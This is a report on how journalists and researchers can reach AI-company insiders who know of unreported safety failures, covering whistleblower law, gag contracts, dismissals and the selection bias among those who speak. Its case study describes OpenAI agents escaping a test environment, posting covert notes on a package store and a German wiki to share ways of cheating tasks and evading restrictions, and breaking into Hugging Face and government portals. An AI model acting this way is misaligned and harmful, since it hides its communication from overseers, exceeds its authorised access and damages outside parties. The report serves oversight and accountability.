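# Reaching AI company insiders who know of unreported safety failures, and the selection bias in who answers

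## Who the insiders are and what only they know

AI companies test and use their systems internally before the public sees them, and some of what goes wrong in that period never becomes public. Employees, contractors and outside testers see these failures. Journalists, nonprofits, researchers and regulators try to reach these insiders because companies choose which events to describe in their own statements. Most insiders who know something will not speak openly, and the few who do may differ from the rest in ways that matter. Anyone who collects their accounts therefore has to ask whether each account is true and how well it represents what other insiders know.

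### Basic terms

An *insider* is anyone with non-public knowledge of a developer's systems or conduct. Insiders include current and former staff, contractors, outside evaluators (people or organisations that test a model with the developer's permission) and data workers (people who write, label or rate the material a model learns from).

In this report, an *incident* is an event in which an AI system or its developer caused harm, or broke a safety limit or commitment. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An event can be both, as when a system breaks a safety limit by escaping its test environment but damages nothing. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, instead treat near misses as one kind of incident and "harm events" as the other, and they note that no consensus definition of an AI "incident" had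 emerged by July 2025. The definition matters because a company that counts only damage can truthfully report far fewer incidents than one that counts every escape.

An incident is *unreported* when someone inside the company knows of it but nobody has disclosed it to the public or a regulator. The term excludes failures that nobody has noticed, which no insider can reveal.

### Three ways to raise a concern

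People often use "whistleblowing" for three different acts, which Karl Koch distinguished in an interview on *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Koch founded the initiative, a Berlin nonprofit that supports concerned insiders. A person can raise a concern internally with a manager, a compliance office or the board, report it to a regulator (a public authority with some power over the company), or go public by posting under their own name or talking to a journalist. A channel to a journalist or regulator is *confidential* if the recipient knows who the source is but promises not to reveal it, and *anonymous* if the recipient never learns the source's name.

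Koch said that most cases start inside the company, though many people picture a leak to the press like Edward Snowden's. Koch recalled that, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, more than 70 percent of the people who went to it had first raised the matter internally. That figure covers only people who reached the regulator, so it doesn't count those who complained to a manager and stopped there.

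The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had taken the internal route. As an outside tester of OpenAI's model GPT-4, Labenz thought the testing project was too small and the model's safety measures ineffective. After asking friends in the field for advice, Labenz took the concern to OpenAI's board, and OpenAI then dropped Labenz from the programme. Labenz saw the three routes as successive steps, each with more personal risk and less control over what happens next. Koch agreed that most insiders see it that way, but wanted to distinguish what they believe from what the law allows them to do.

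An insider's report to a regulator also differs from the reports companies may have to file. As of November 2025, Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions that had adopted incident-reporting mandates for general-purpose AI: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. Under such a mandate, the company decides which incidents meet the reporting threshold. An employee who disagrees still has to choose one of the three routes or not report.

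### How many people know

Few people have close knowledge of the most serious problems. In the same 2025 interview, Labenz estimated that "perhaps just hundreds or maybe low thousands of people globally" would be in a position to spot and raise critical concerns over the next few years. He would bet that only a few dozen of them would ever seriously consider sounding an alarm. Nobody has counted them, and Labenz gives money and time to Koch's organisation, so these numbers are best read as order-of-magnitude guesses.

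People outside this core can also know of failures. A data worker may see a model's harmful answers and the instructions for handling them without learning what managers did about those answers. Evaluators can see much more. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. People outside OpenAI's staff therefore knew of these failures before the public did.

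Even full employees seldom see everything. To protect trade secrets, companies adopt need-to-know rules that give each person only the information their task requires. As a side effect, few people can describe an incident from beginning to end. Knowledge also splits up without any formal rule, because different teams watch different systems. OpenAI's account of the summer of 2026 documents this in unusual detail.

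### The OpenAI break-outs of 2026

The case concerns *agents*, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In a technical report published in August, OpenAI traced the first signs to the spring. On 12 May an agent that could not access a file it needed left a note for other agents in an internal store of software packages. More notes followed, and the store became a message board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in the store to reach the internet. Around that time one internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access.

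On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and saw that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know of the message board or grasp its significance. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

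At least three groups each knew part of what happened. A reporter who reached someone on the first team in June would have heard about odd notes and a leak to the internet. A responder would have described an alarm with a known cause. Both accounts would have been accurate, but neither would have shown the reporter how serious the sequence was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summed up the report as a record of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. That is easier to see with all the information together than it was for anyone who knew only one part.

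The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, apparently to find answers to their test tasks. Hugging Face went public first, announcing on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken in and that the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. Its responders did not find stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files until 20 July, after a new alarm inside OpenAI. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) made its first public statement on 21 July.

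OpenAI then brought in two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse how the models had behaved. They produced 91 pages, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. In a letter drawing on reporting by The New York Times, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) objected that the company had dictated the terms of the review and limited other access. Evaluators are therefore insiders, but the developer can limit which events they examine.

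### The incidents that came out later

The next disclosure came from people with no access. In late August a group of researchers that included Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd searched the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on a German-language wiki for programmers. The agents had used the site as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around OpenAI's restrictions. The activity had begun in May. Seetharaman and Satter of Reuters broke the story on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents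 took over a wiki* (2026).

Others then joined the search, and within five days six sets of investigators had each found traces of the same agents on more websites. The agents' activity was closer to spam than to hacking. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, could not verify every claim. All the investigators they spoke to put the number of sites above ten, but the counts differed (one researcher had 18, Von Arx's group 23), and Von Arx cautioned that every estimate was incomplete.

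On 23 September the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a more serious incident, in which an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending had gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026) dates the break-in to 18 June and OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August, so the incident went undetected for 54 days. People at OpenAI then knew about it for 30 days before the company notified the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. During those 30 days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister and did not mention it.

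On the day of Albanese's announcement, Transluce, an independent research lab, published evidence that agents had probed three other websites in May and June, including one belonging to an Australian health institute. The evidence came from the public records of a web-scanning service. Some scans are private, and Transluce could not rule out successful attempts that left no public record, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026).

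Two days later The New York Times, citing security researchers and a person familiar with the episodes, reported on OpenAI agents' activity on US government sites. According to the summary above The Irish Times' reprint, *OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites* (2026), the events took place without OpenAI's knowledge. One agent had used login details it found online to fetch public census data. Others had reposted public data from the SEC, and Transluce found that an agent had tried and failed to hack the Education Department's website. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reported that OpenAI confirmed the first two episodes, was still investigating the third, and said that none of them amounted to a breach.

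Altman conceded that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* quoted the explanation that the company was trying to balance transparency against "gaining a clear understanding", and that Hugging Face remained the most severe event it had seen. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had wanted to finish investigating the Australian case before sending the agencies a full report, but conceded that it should have shared its early results sooner.

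This explanation is partly right, since an early statement can be wrong and a review of months of agent activity takes time. But Hugging Face published within days, before it knew who had attacked it, and said plainly what it did not know. The explanation also does not fit the German wiki very well. OpenAI said that activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in that report, and it gave no reason when Reuters asked why it had kept the matter quiet. Members of Congress had asked about such events more generally, with little more success. A follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office listed, among the questions still open, how many times in the past year an internally deployed model had acted outside its authorised boundary, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to anyone.

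Outsiders could reconstruct much of this from the public pages the agents had written on, but not the company's side of it. Server logs showed OpenAI employees visiting the German wiki after the episode, which suggested that the company knew, but it took two people familiar with the matter to tell Seetharaman and Satter that officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it secret. Four people said investigators who wanted to widen the inquiry met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. The dispute is about meetings and messages that left nothing on the open web. The advice on 27 June to let the test continue also left nothing there, and became public only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

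### Why volunteers are not a fair sample

Insiders who come forward probably differ from those who do not, which complicates the search for them. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, another leading developer, in September 2026 and publicly accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives, a colleague wrote in a staff chat: "It's what we've all been saying." A New York Times article carried by The Irish Times, based on talks with a dozen employees, described private chats and dinners at several companies where staff had shared such worries well before a few of them spoke up. Unlike Coxon, who had decided to leave, those who stayed had jobs to keep. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is unlikely to have encouraged them to speak. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) attacked that dismissal. People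 also differ in what they know. The person best placed to explain why nobody stopped the test on 27 June is whoever gave that advice, and few people volunteer an account of their own mistake. These differences create *selection bias*, which is error that arises because those who answer differ from those who do not in the very thing under study. The bias can make a company look worse or better than it is. Twelve volunteers who all describe reckless managers may come from a company where most of the staff would agree, or from one where only those twelve would. A company from which nobody has come forward may have had no incidents, or its staff may be too frightened, too loyal or too poorly informed to mention them.

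## What keeps insiders silent: contracts, dismissals and gaps in the law

Some of the reasons insiders keep quiet are documented in contracts, dismissal records and statutes. A contract can make criticizing the company expensive, and a dismissal can show the remaining staff that they could lose their jobs for doing what a colleague did. Whistleblower law is meant to reduce these risks, but in the United States it covers only some insiders and some kinds of report, and it gives almost no protection to a person who talks to a journalist.

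### Contracts that forbid criticism

A *nondisclosure agreement* forbids a person to share confidential information, and a *non-disparagement agreement* forbids them to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. Until 2024 OpenAI included both in its exit papers for staff, who risked losing money they had already earned if they did not comply.

AI developers pay staff partly in equity (shares or similar stakes), which *vests*, meaning that it becomes the employee's own in stages. According to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from a legal research institute, people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement or give up their vested equity. Anyone who signed promised not to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life. Vox, which broke the story in May 2024, reported that signatories could not acknowledge that the agreement existed. An outsider who met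 a silent former employee therefore could not tell whether that person had no complaints or had signed away the right to voice them.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign an agreement containing a non-disparagement clause. He was prepared to lose his equity, which *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts at nearly $2 million, but OpenAI did not take it. After the press reported the story, OpenAI apologised and promised to drop the terms from future contracts. It also released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause and told them it had not cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed.

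Press coverage caused this change, and no court ruled on the old terms. As LawAI points out, the law that allowed them has not changed. US courts usually let adults sign away their rights. A judge may refuse to enforce an agreement that silences a legitimate whistleblower, but nobody can count on that, and the doubt is enough to deter people.

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, they wrote, because those laws deal with illegal conduct and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

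- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to stop withholding vested pay as a punishment for it;
- to set up an anonymous process for raising such concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
- to support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- not to retaliate against people who make confidential information about risks public after other processes have failed.

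Six of the thirteen people who signed the letter about the freedom to speak withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

Google DeepMind's own restrictions became public in autumn 2026. On 21 October Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London who had resigned over Google's work with the US and Israeli militaries, told the BBC that in principle she could not criticise Google for the rest of her life. The same day Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left, posted the clause restricting him, from a confidentiality agreement he had signed in 2024. He wrote that it had no exemption for legally protected disclosures, and that he had complained formally in September without result. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, drawing on Washington Post reporting, adds that Liguori's interview prompted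 current staff in Britain to check their own contracts, and some found the same wording.

A clause that people had forgotten or never noticed cannot explain their silence before October, but it may well affect them now. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that two current employees who talked to the Post insisted on anonymity because they feared action from the company.

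British law already voids any contract term that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure, under section 43J of the Employment Rights Act 1996. Protected disclosures include information tending to show a danger to health and safety. One of the two employees doubted that Google could enforce the ban and said, "If it's not enforceable then the reason is to basically intimidate people." On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. A few days later a spokesperson said that new hires would no longer have a restriction that outlasts their employment. According to IBTimes UK, existing contracts remain unchanged. Colleagues may therefore have signed different terms, depending on when they joined.

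### What a dismissal costs

A company can also silence its staff without relying on contracts, by dismissing one employee in view of the others. Dismissal is unusually expensive for employees in this industry. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) cites self-reported data that put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. US whistleblower statutes do not explicitly say that a person who wins a retaliation case gets lost equity back, although Ganz and Koch think earlier court decisions make it likely. Many of the staff are also not US citizens, and dismissal can end their right to stay in the country, which makes it hard to pursue a claim there.

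Outsiders often cannot establish why someone was dismissed. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation, and that current employees can see this.

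### The three researchers OpenAI dismissed

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside evaluator METR during METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also helped investigate the break-in, and was trying to get AI companies to commit to *monitorability*, the ability to follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice misbehavior. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies used the term in an open letter in July.

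The Wall Street Journal first reported, citing sources, that OpenAI had let three researchers go for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI did not name the researchers. It said that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, that the misconduct went beyond sharing material with an outside group, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

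On 8 October the three gave their own accounts on X. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but by his account, which The Indian Express (2026) reprinted, nobody told him what he had said or done wrong, or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak had spent months warning colleagues that they were losing the ability to monitor what agents think, and he believed these warnings were the real reason.

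Balesni wrote that OpenAI had faulted him for speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a joint letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, the three said that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and that board members and executives had known of his work and supported it.

OpenAI told Wang, by contrast, that she had lost her job for opening an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and that the IT department had not removed her access when she no longer needed it and asked them to. According to Financial Express, she said that she then opened a sensitive message by mistake, told the executive at once and asked IT again to remove her access. The three also denied being the source of an article in The Information,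 a technology news site, about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor.

OpenAI said on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company denied that the decision had anything to do with safety concerns or with speaking out, and declined to discuss individual cases. It told National Public Radio that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), which carried that report, adds that METR declined to comment and that none of the three answered interview requests.

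Both sides say that Korbak's and Balesni's dismissals involved information and outside organisations, and OpenAI endorsed the letter's recommendations, which included keeping outside auditors inside the company. The three had feared that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to pull back from METR. That has not happened. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, lists METR among four organisations that will work inside the company.

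OpenAI has not published which rules the three broke, what information was involved, who received it or what the further breach of trust was. It has also not said whether it explained that breach to them. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell a pretext from a serious violation. The company may have sound legal reasons to keep a personnel matter private. It may also have learned from an earlier case that giving details can hurt it. OpenAI told Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former researcher there, exactly what he was fired for, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that he thinks this made the company look worse.

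Korbak's firing discourages other OpenAI staff from speaking, whoever is right about the reason for it. If the company fired him for his warnings, a researcher who talks to METR every week has reason to keep quiet. If it fired him for a real breach that it will not describe, the researcher cannot tell whether their own emails contain a similar breach, so saying less is still the safest course. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". A clear answer would help in either case, because staff would know which conversations are safe.

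The size of the effect is harder to judge. The claim that former colleagues were now afraid to speak came from the three, who have an interest in the dispute. Mowshowitz observed that people still at OpenAI had offered no comment. Fear could explain that silence, but so could legal advice or a belief that the company was right.

### Protection under California law

California's law matters most, since most of the companies that build the leading US models have their headquarters there. Section 1102.5 of its Labor Code forbids an employer to retaliate against an employee who reports what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of law. The employee can report to a government agency, a superior or a colleague with the authority to investigate. The protection is limited to suspected violations of law. LawAI gives the example of a safety tester who finds that a model, once its safeguards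 are bypassed with a little effort, gives excellent help to someone making a biological weapon. If the company releases the model anyway and no law forbids it, section 1102.5 does not protect a tester who tells the government.

SB 53, a California law on developers of the most powerful models that took effect in January 2026, closes part of that gap. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of SB 53 itself, such as a materially false public statement about catastrophic risk or a failure to tell the state about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. But only a "covered employee" is protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law. The statute, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines this as an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That could include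 everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, depending on how broadly it is read.

The danger must also come from a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The statute counts such a risk only if it involves the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

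SB 53 is fairly strong where it applies. A developer cannot use a contract to prevent a protected report. If a covered employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way regardless. A judge considering a temporary order against the company must also weigh the chilling effect on other covered employees, according to the statute on FindLaw. The state's penalty of up to $10,000 per violation is small for companies that can have more than $500 million in annual revenue, and an employee's lawsuit for damages is a more serious threat.

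None of this protects a person who goes to the press or to a private evaluator. That matters for the October dismissals, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI, so contact with it is not in itself a protected report under either California law. Korbak's warnings to his superiors might be protected if he had reasonable cause to believe that they concerned a catastrophic risk, but an employer might still object that raising such concerns was part of his job. Lawyers call this *duty speech*, and Ganz and Koch warn that US states do not protect it consistently. People whose job is to find failures may therefore have a weaker claim than a colleague who finds one by accident.

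The law covers near misses least well. When OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki as a message board in May 2026, nobody was hurt. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An employee who wanted to tell the state about the wiki would have had to argue that the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed such a risk, or find another law that the episode might have broken. The Hugging Face break-in would have made an easier case, since breaking into computer systems is a crime when a person does it. Yet investigators need insiders most for near misses, because these often leave no victim who could report them.

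### Protection in Europe and the pending US bill

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. It reaches much further than California's laws, covering employees, former employees, job applicants, the self-employed, volunteers and people who work for contractors and suppliers. It also covers colleagues and relatives who might suffer retaliation, and organisations connected to the whistleblower through work. Cancelling a supplier's contract counts as retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach. They can report first to the company or directly to an authority, which must acknowledge the report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

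The Directive can also protect someone who goes public if they have already reported to an authority and nobody took appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. California offers no comparable protection. The Directive only covers information about breaches of EU law, so it excludes dangers that the AI Act does not address. National courts apply it through national statutes, which makes it most useful to people who work in a member state. It may not save the job of an engineer with a Californian contract, and staff in London depend on British law instead.

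The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025, would create the first federal whistleblower protection written for the AI industry. Under the bill's text, it would protect reports about violations of federal law and about any failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, with no threshold of 50 casualties. Current and former employees and independent contractors could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a superior. Those who won a retaliation case would get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights. Going to the press would remain unprotected.

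In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Grassley then tried to pass the act by unanimous consent in late September, but Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed it as pending on 5 November. Congress had not settled the final defence bill at the start of December (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Until Congress passes new protections, insiders can rely only on existing law.

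### Four insiders compared

The table sets out whether each law would protect a person who reports to a suitable authority and then suffers retaliation by the developer.

| Insider | California, section 1102.5 | California, SB 53 | EU Directive | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Yes, for suspected violations of law | Yes, for breaches of SB 53; for catastrophic risks only if "covered" | Yes, for breaches of the AI Act | Yes, including for dangers that break no law |
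| Former employee | Uncertain if the report comes after leaving | Uncertain if the report comes after leaving | Yes | Yes |
| Contractor | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | No, unless a court treats them as an employee | Yes | Yes |
| Outside evaluator | No | No | Probably | Only if the developer pays them for the work |

A developer can no longer fire its former employees, so they have less need of the protection against dismissal that California's statutes were mainly written to provide. They still have reason to fear a lawsuit over a contract, the loss of equity they have not yet sold, and a bad word to the next employer.

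SB 53 protects only employees. The early version that LawAI analysed also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, a scope LawAI thought close to ideal. Excluding contractors matters because developers often give them safety work, such as *red-teaming*, in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* concludes that the law's dense wording makes the protection look broader than it is.

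The most likely punishment for an outside evaluator is losing access. Nathan Labenz lost his place in OpenAI's testing programme after taking a concern to the board, and neither California law would have treated that as retaliation. The proposed federal act defines an employer as someone who pays a person for work, so it would not cover an unpaid tester. An evaluation firm's employee might have a claim only against the firm.

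### The companies' case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some information confidential. A *trade secret* is information that has economic value because others do not know it, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to protect. An AI developer's most valuable trade secrets are a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run a copy. LawAI argues that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could obtain a rival's secrets by hiring the rival's staff. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. The public also has an interest in some secrecy, since a detailed account of a dangerous capability could help a criminal or a hostile government reproduce it.

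In September 2026 two US senators, one from each party, introduced a bill on insider threats at the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. According to The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026), suppliers would have to describe how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of model weights. Such measures also make it easier to trace an employee who talks to a reporter. A company can fairly object to letting each employee decide alone what is safe to share, because a well-meaning researcher may not know that a harmless-looking log contains a password or reveals an unfixed flaw.

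These arguments justify withholding weights, training methods, working instructions for getting past safeguards, and unfixed security flaws, but they do not justify hiding that an incident took place, when it began, which limit the system broke, who knew, and whether anyone told the people affected. OpenAI's technical report on the summer of 2026 contains much of this kind of information, including the dates when staff noticed the agents' message board, and the company evidently judged it safe to publish. A ban on criticism is harder still to defend on these grounds, because it applies even when a person reveals no secret.

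Some information is both a trade secret and a safety concern. If a developer adopts a model design that makes reasoning harder to monitor, the design may be a genuine trade secret, but the loss of monitoring is a safety problem that outsiders have reason to know about. A confidential report to someone competent to judge it serves both secrecy and safety better than publication or silence. US law only partly allows for such reports. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity if they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover reports of dangers that break no law, or disclosures to journalists or nonprofits.

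### What to know before approaching anyone

Anyone recruiting insiders as sources, whether a reporter, a researcher or a nonprofit, therefore needs to know which legal protections cover disclosures made to them. A California employee has legal protection when reporting a crime to the state attorney general, but loses most of it when telling the same story to a newspaper. A recruiter who cannot offer legal protection should say so before the insider reveals anything, and should not let a promise of confidentiality be mistaken for immunity.

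The recruiter should also try to learn, without pressing, whether the person is an employee or a contractor, which country's law governs their contract, when they signed it and whether they signed another on leaving. Unsold equity and a visa that depends on the job can matter more than any contract clause. Someone who cannot discuss their exit agreement may be obliged not to mention it. An independent lawyer can read the papers and explain the risks. If the matter involves a suspected crime, the lawyer is also one of the few people to whom an insider can safely describe a trade secret. The AI Whistleblower Initiative keeps a list of lawyers who take such cases for free. The company's lawyers are no substitute, because they owe their duty to the company.

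Even the first message carries a risk for the insider, because a record of contact with outside safety organisations may count against someone who has revealed nothing. Two of the three researchers dismissed in October said that OpenAI had objected to such contact. A recruiter should avoid work accounts and devices from the start. The first questions should be about events and decisions, such as when an alarm went off and who chose to continue the test. A request for internal files, code or model details would expose the insider to a trade secret claim before anyone knew whether the information was worth that risk.

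## Finding and approaching people who have not volunteered

The people best placed to describe an unreported incident seldom come forward, so anyone who wants their accounts has to look for them. Starting with the kind of incident works better than starting with a list of employees, which tends to lead to whoever is easiest to find. The next step is to work out which jobs would have brought someone into contact with that kind of incident, and then how to reach the people in those jobs.

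### Working out who could have seen it

Karl Koch of the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) told The Cognitive Revolution in 2025 that at least one leading AI company had, in effect, no working monitoring for about three to four weeks after a major release. Koch did not name the company. A reporter who wanted to confirm this would list the engineers who maintain the monitoring system, the analysts who normally read its alerts, whoever was on call that month and the managers who kept the model available. Contractors who review flagged conversations might have noticed that they suddenly had little work. The researchers who trained the model are much easier to find, but they may never have heard about the failure.

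The list of people to approach depends on the incident. When an agent escapes from a test, as OpenAI's agents did in 2026, the first people to approach are the staff who ran the test and the responders who handled the alarms. The victim's security team also knows a lot about the incident and has less reason to protect the developer. When a company cuts a safety test short to meet a launch date, the people to approach are the testers, who know what they skipped, and whoever set the date, who knows why.

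Some of these jobs leave far fewer public traces than others. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found interviewees by searching Google Scholar for papers on AI systems that do AI research, going through the workshops of two large machine-learning conferences, and using personal contacts and recommendations. Of the 25 people they interviewed, seven worked at leading AI companies and four had done so in the past. All eleven were research scientists. That suited a study of researchers' opinions, but the same method would probably miss the people who knew about the broken monitoring, since engineers who keep such systems running rarely publish papers about it. A former colleague who remembers how the teams fitted together can often identify these engineers better than a search engine can.

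The finished list is sensitive even before the searcher contacts anyone on it. It names people who may know a company's secrets, and if the company got hold of it, it could treat them all as suspects. The list should be short, few people should have access to it, and the searcher should remove people as soon as they are ruled out.

### Current staff, leavers and contractors

Usually several people on the list could answer the same question, at very different risk to themselves.

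| Group | What they can offer | What they risk | Where their accounts fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current staff | Recent events, and whether the fault still exists | Job, unvested equity, sometimes a visa | Each may know only one team's part |
| Recent leavers | Events up to their departure, still fresh in memory | Contract claims, unsold equity, references | Cannot say what changed afterwards |
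| Long-gone leavers | How the company works and who decides what | Usually less, though some contracts never expire | Recent events only at second hand |
| Contractors and data workers | Model outputs, and the instructions for handling them | Quick loss of work, with little legal protection | Seldom see what managers decided |

People who recently left the company are usually the best to approach first, because they saw the events themselves and the company can no longer fire them. But their departure dates are public, so if only two people left a team in a given summer, readers can infer that one of them supplied a published detail from that team. Recent leavers are also a biased sample, because some of them left over the issue the searcher is asking about.

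People who left years ago are easier to talk to, but it is also easier to overrate what they know. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, could not have witnessed the break-outs of 2026. Someone in that position can explain how OpenAI worked at the time and suggest whom to ask. If they repeat a story they recently heard from a friend who still works there, the story is a lead to that friend, and it would be a mistake to count them as a second witness.

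Data workers are more numerous than the others and get less attention. AIWI's March 2026 collection of cases includes 16 in which insiders had raised concerns anonymously through journalists over the previous year. In one, from September 2025, more than 30 current and former annotation workers at xAI reported that its model Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. When that many people describe the same kind of output, the company cannot easily tell who said what, which gives each of them some protection. An insider who reports a decision that four managers made in a meeting does not have that protection.

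### Open calls

A public invitation carries little risk for the people it reaches, because nobody has singled them out and they can ignore it without leaving a trace. In 2024 TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* included an invitation to lab employees in the article, where those who shared the worries it described would see it. Some people use public appeals to urge insiders to act rather than to get in touch. In late 2026 Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, urged Anthropic's staff to speak up against a draft federal AI bill that the company had been circulating privately.

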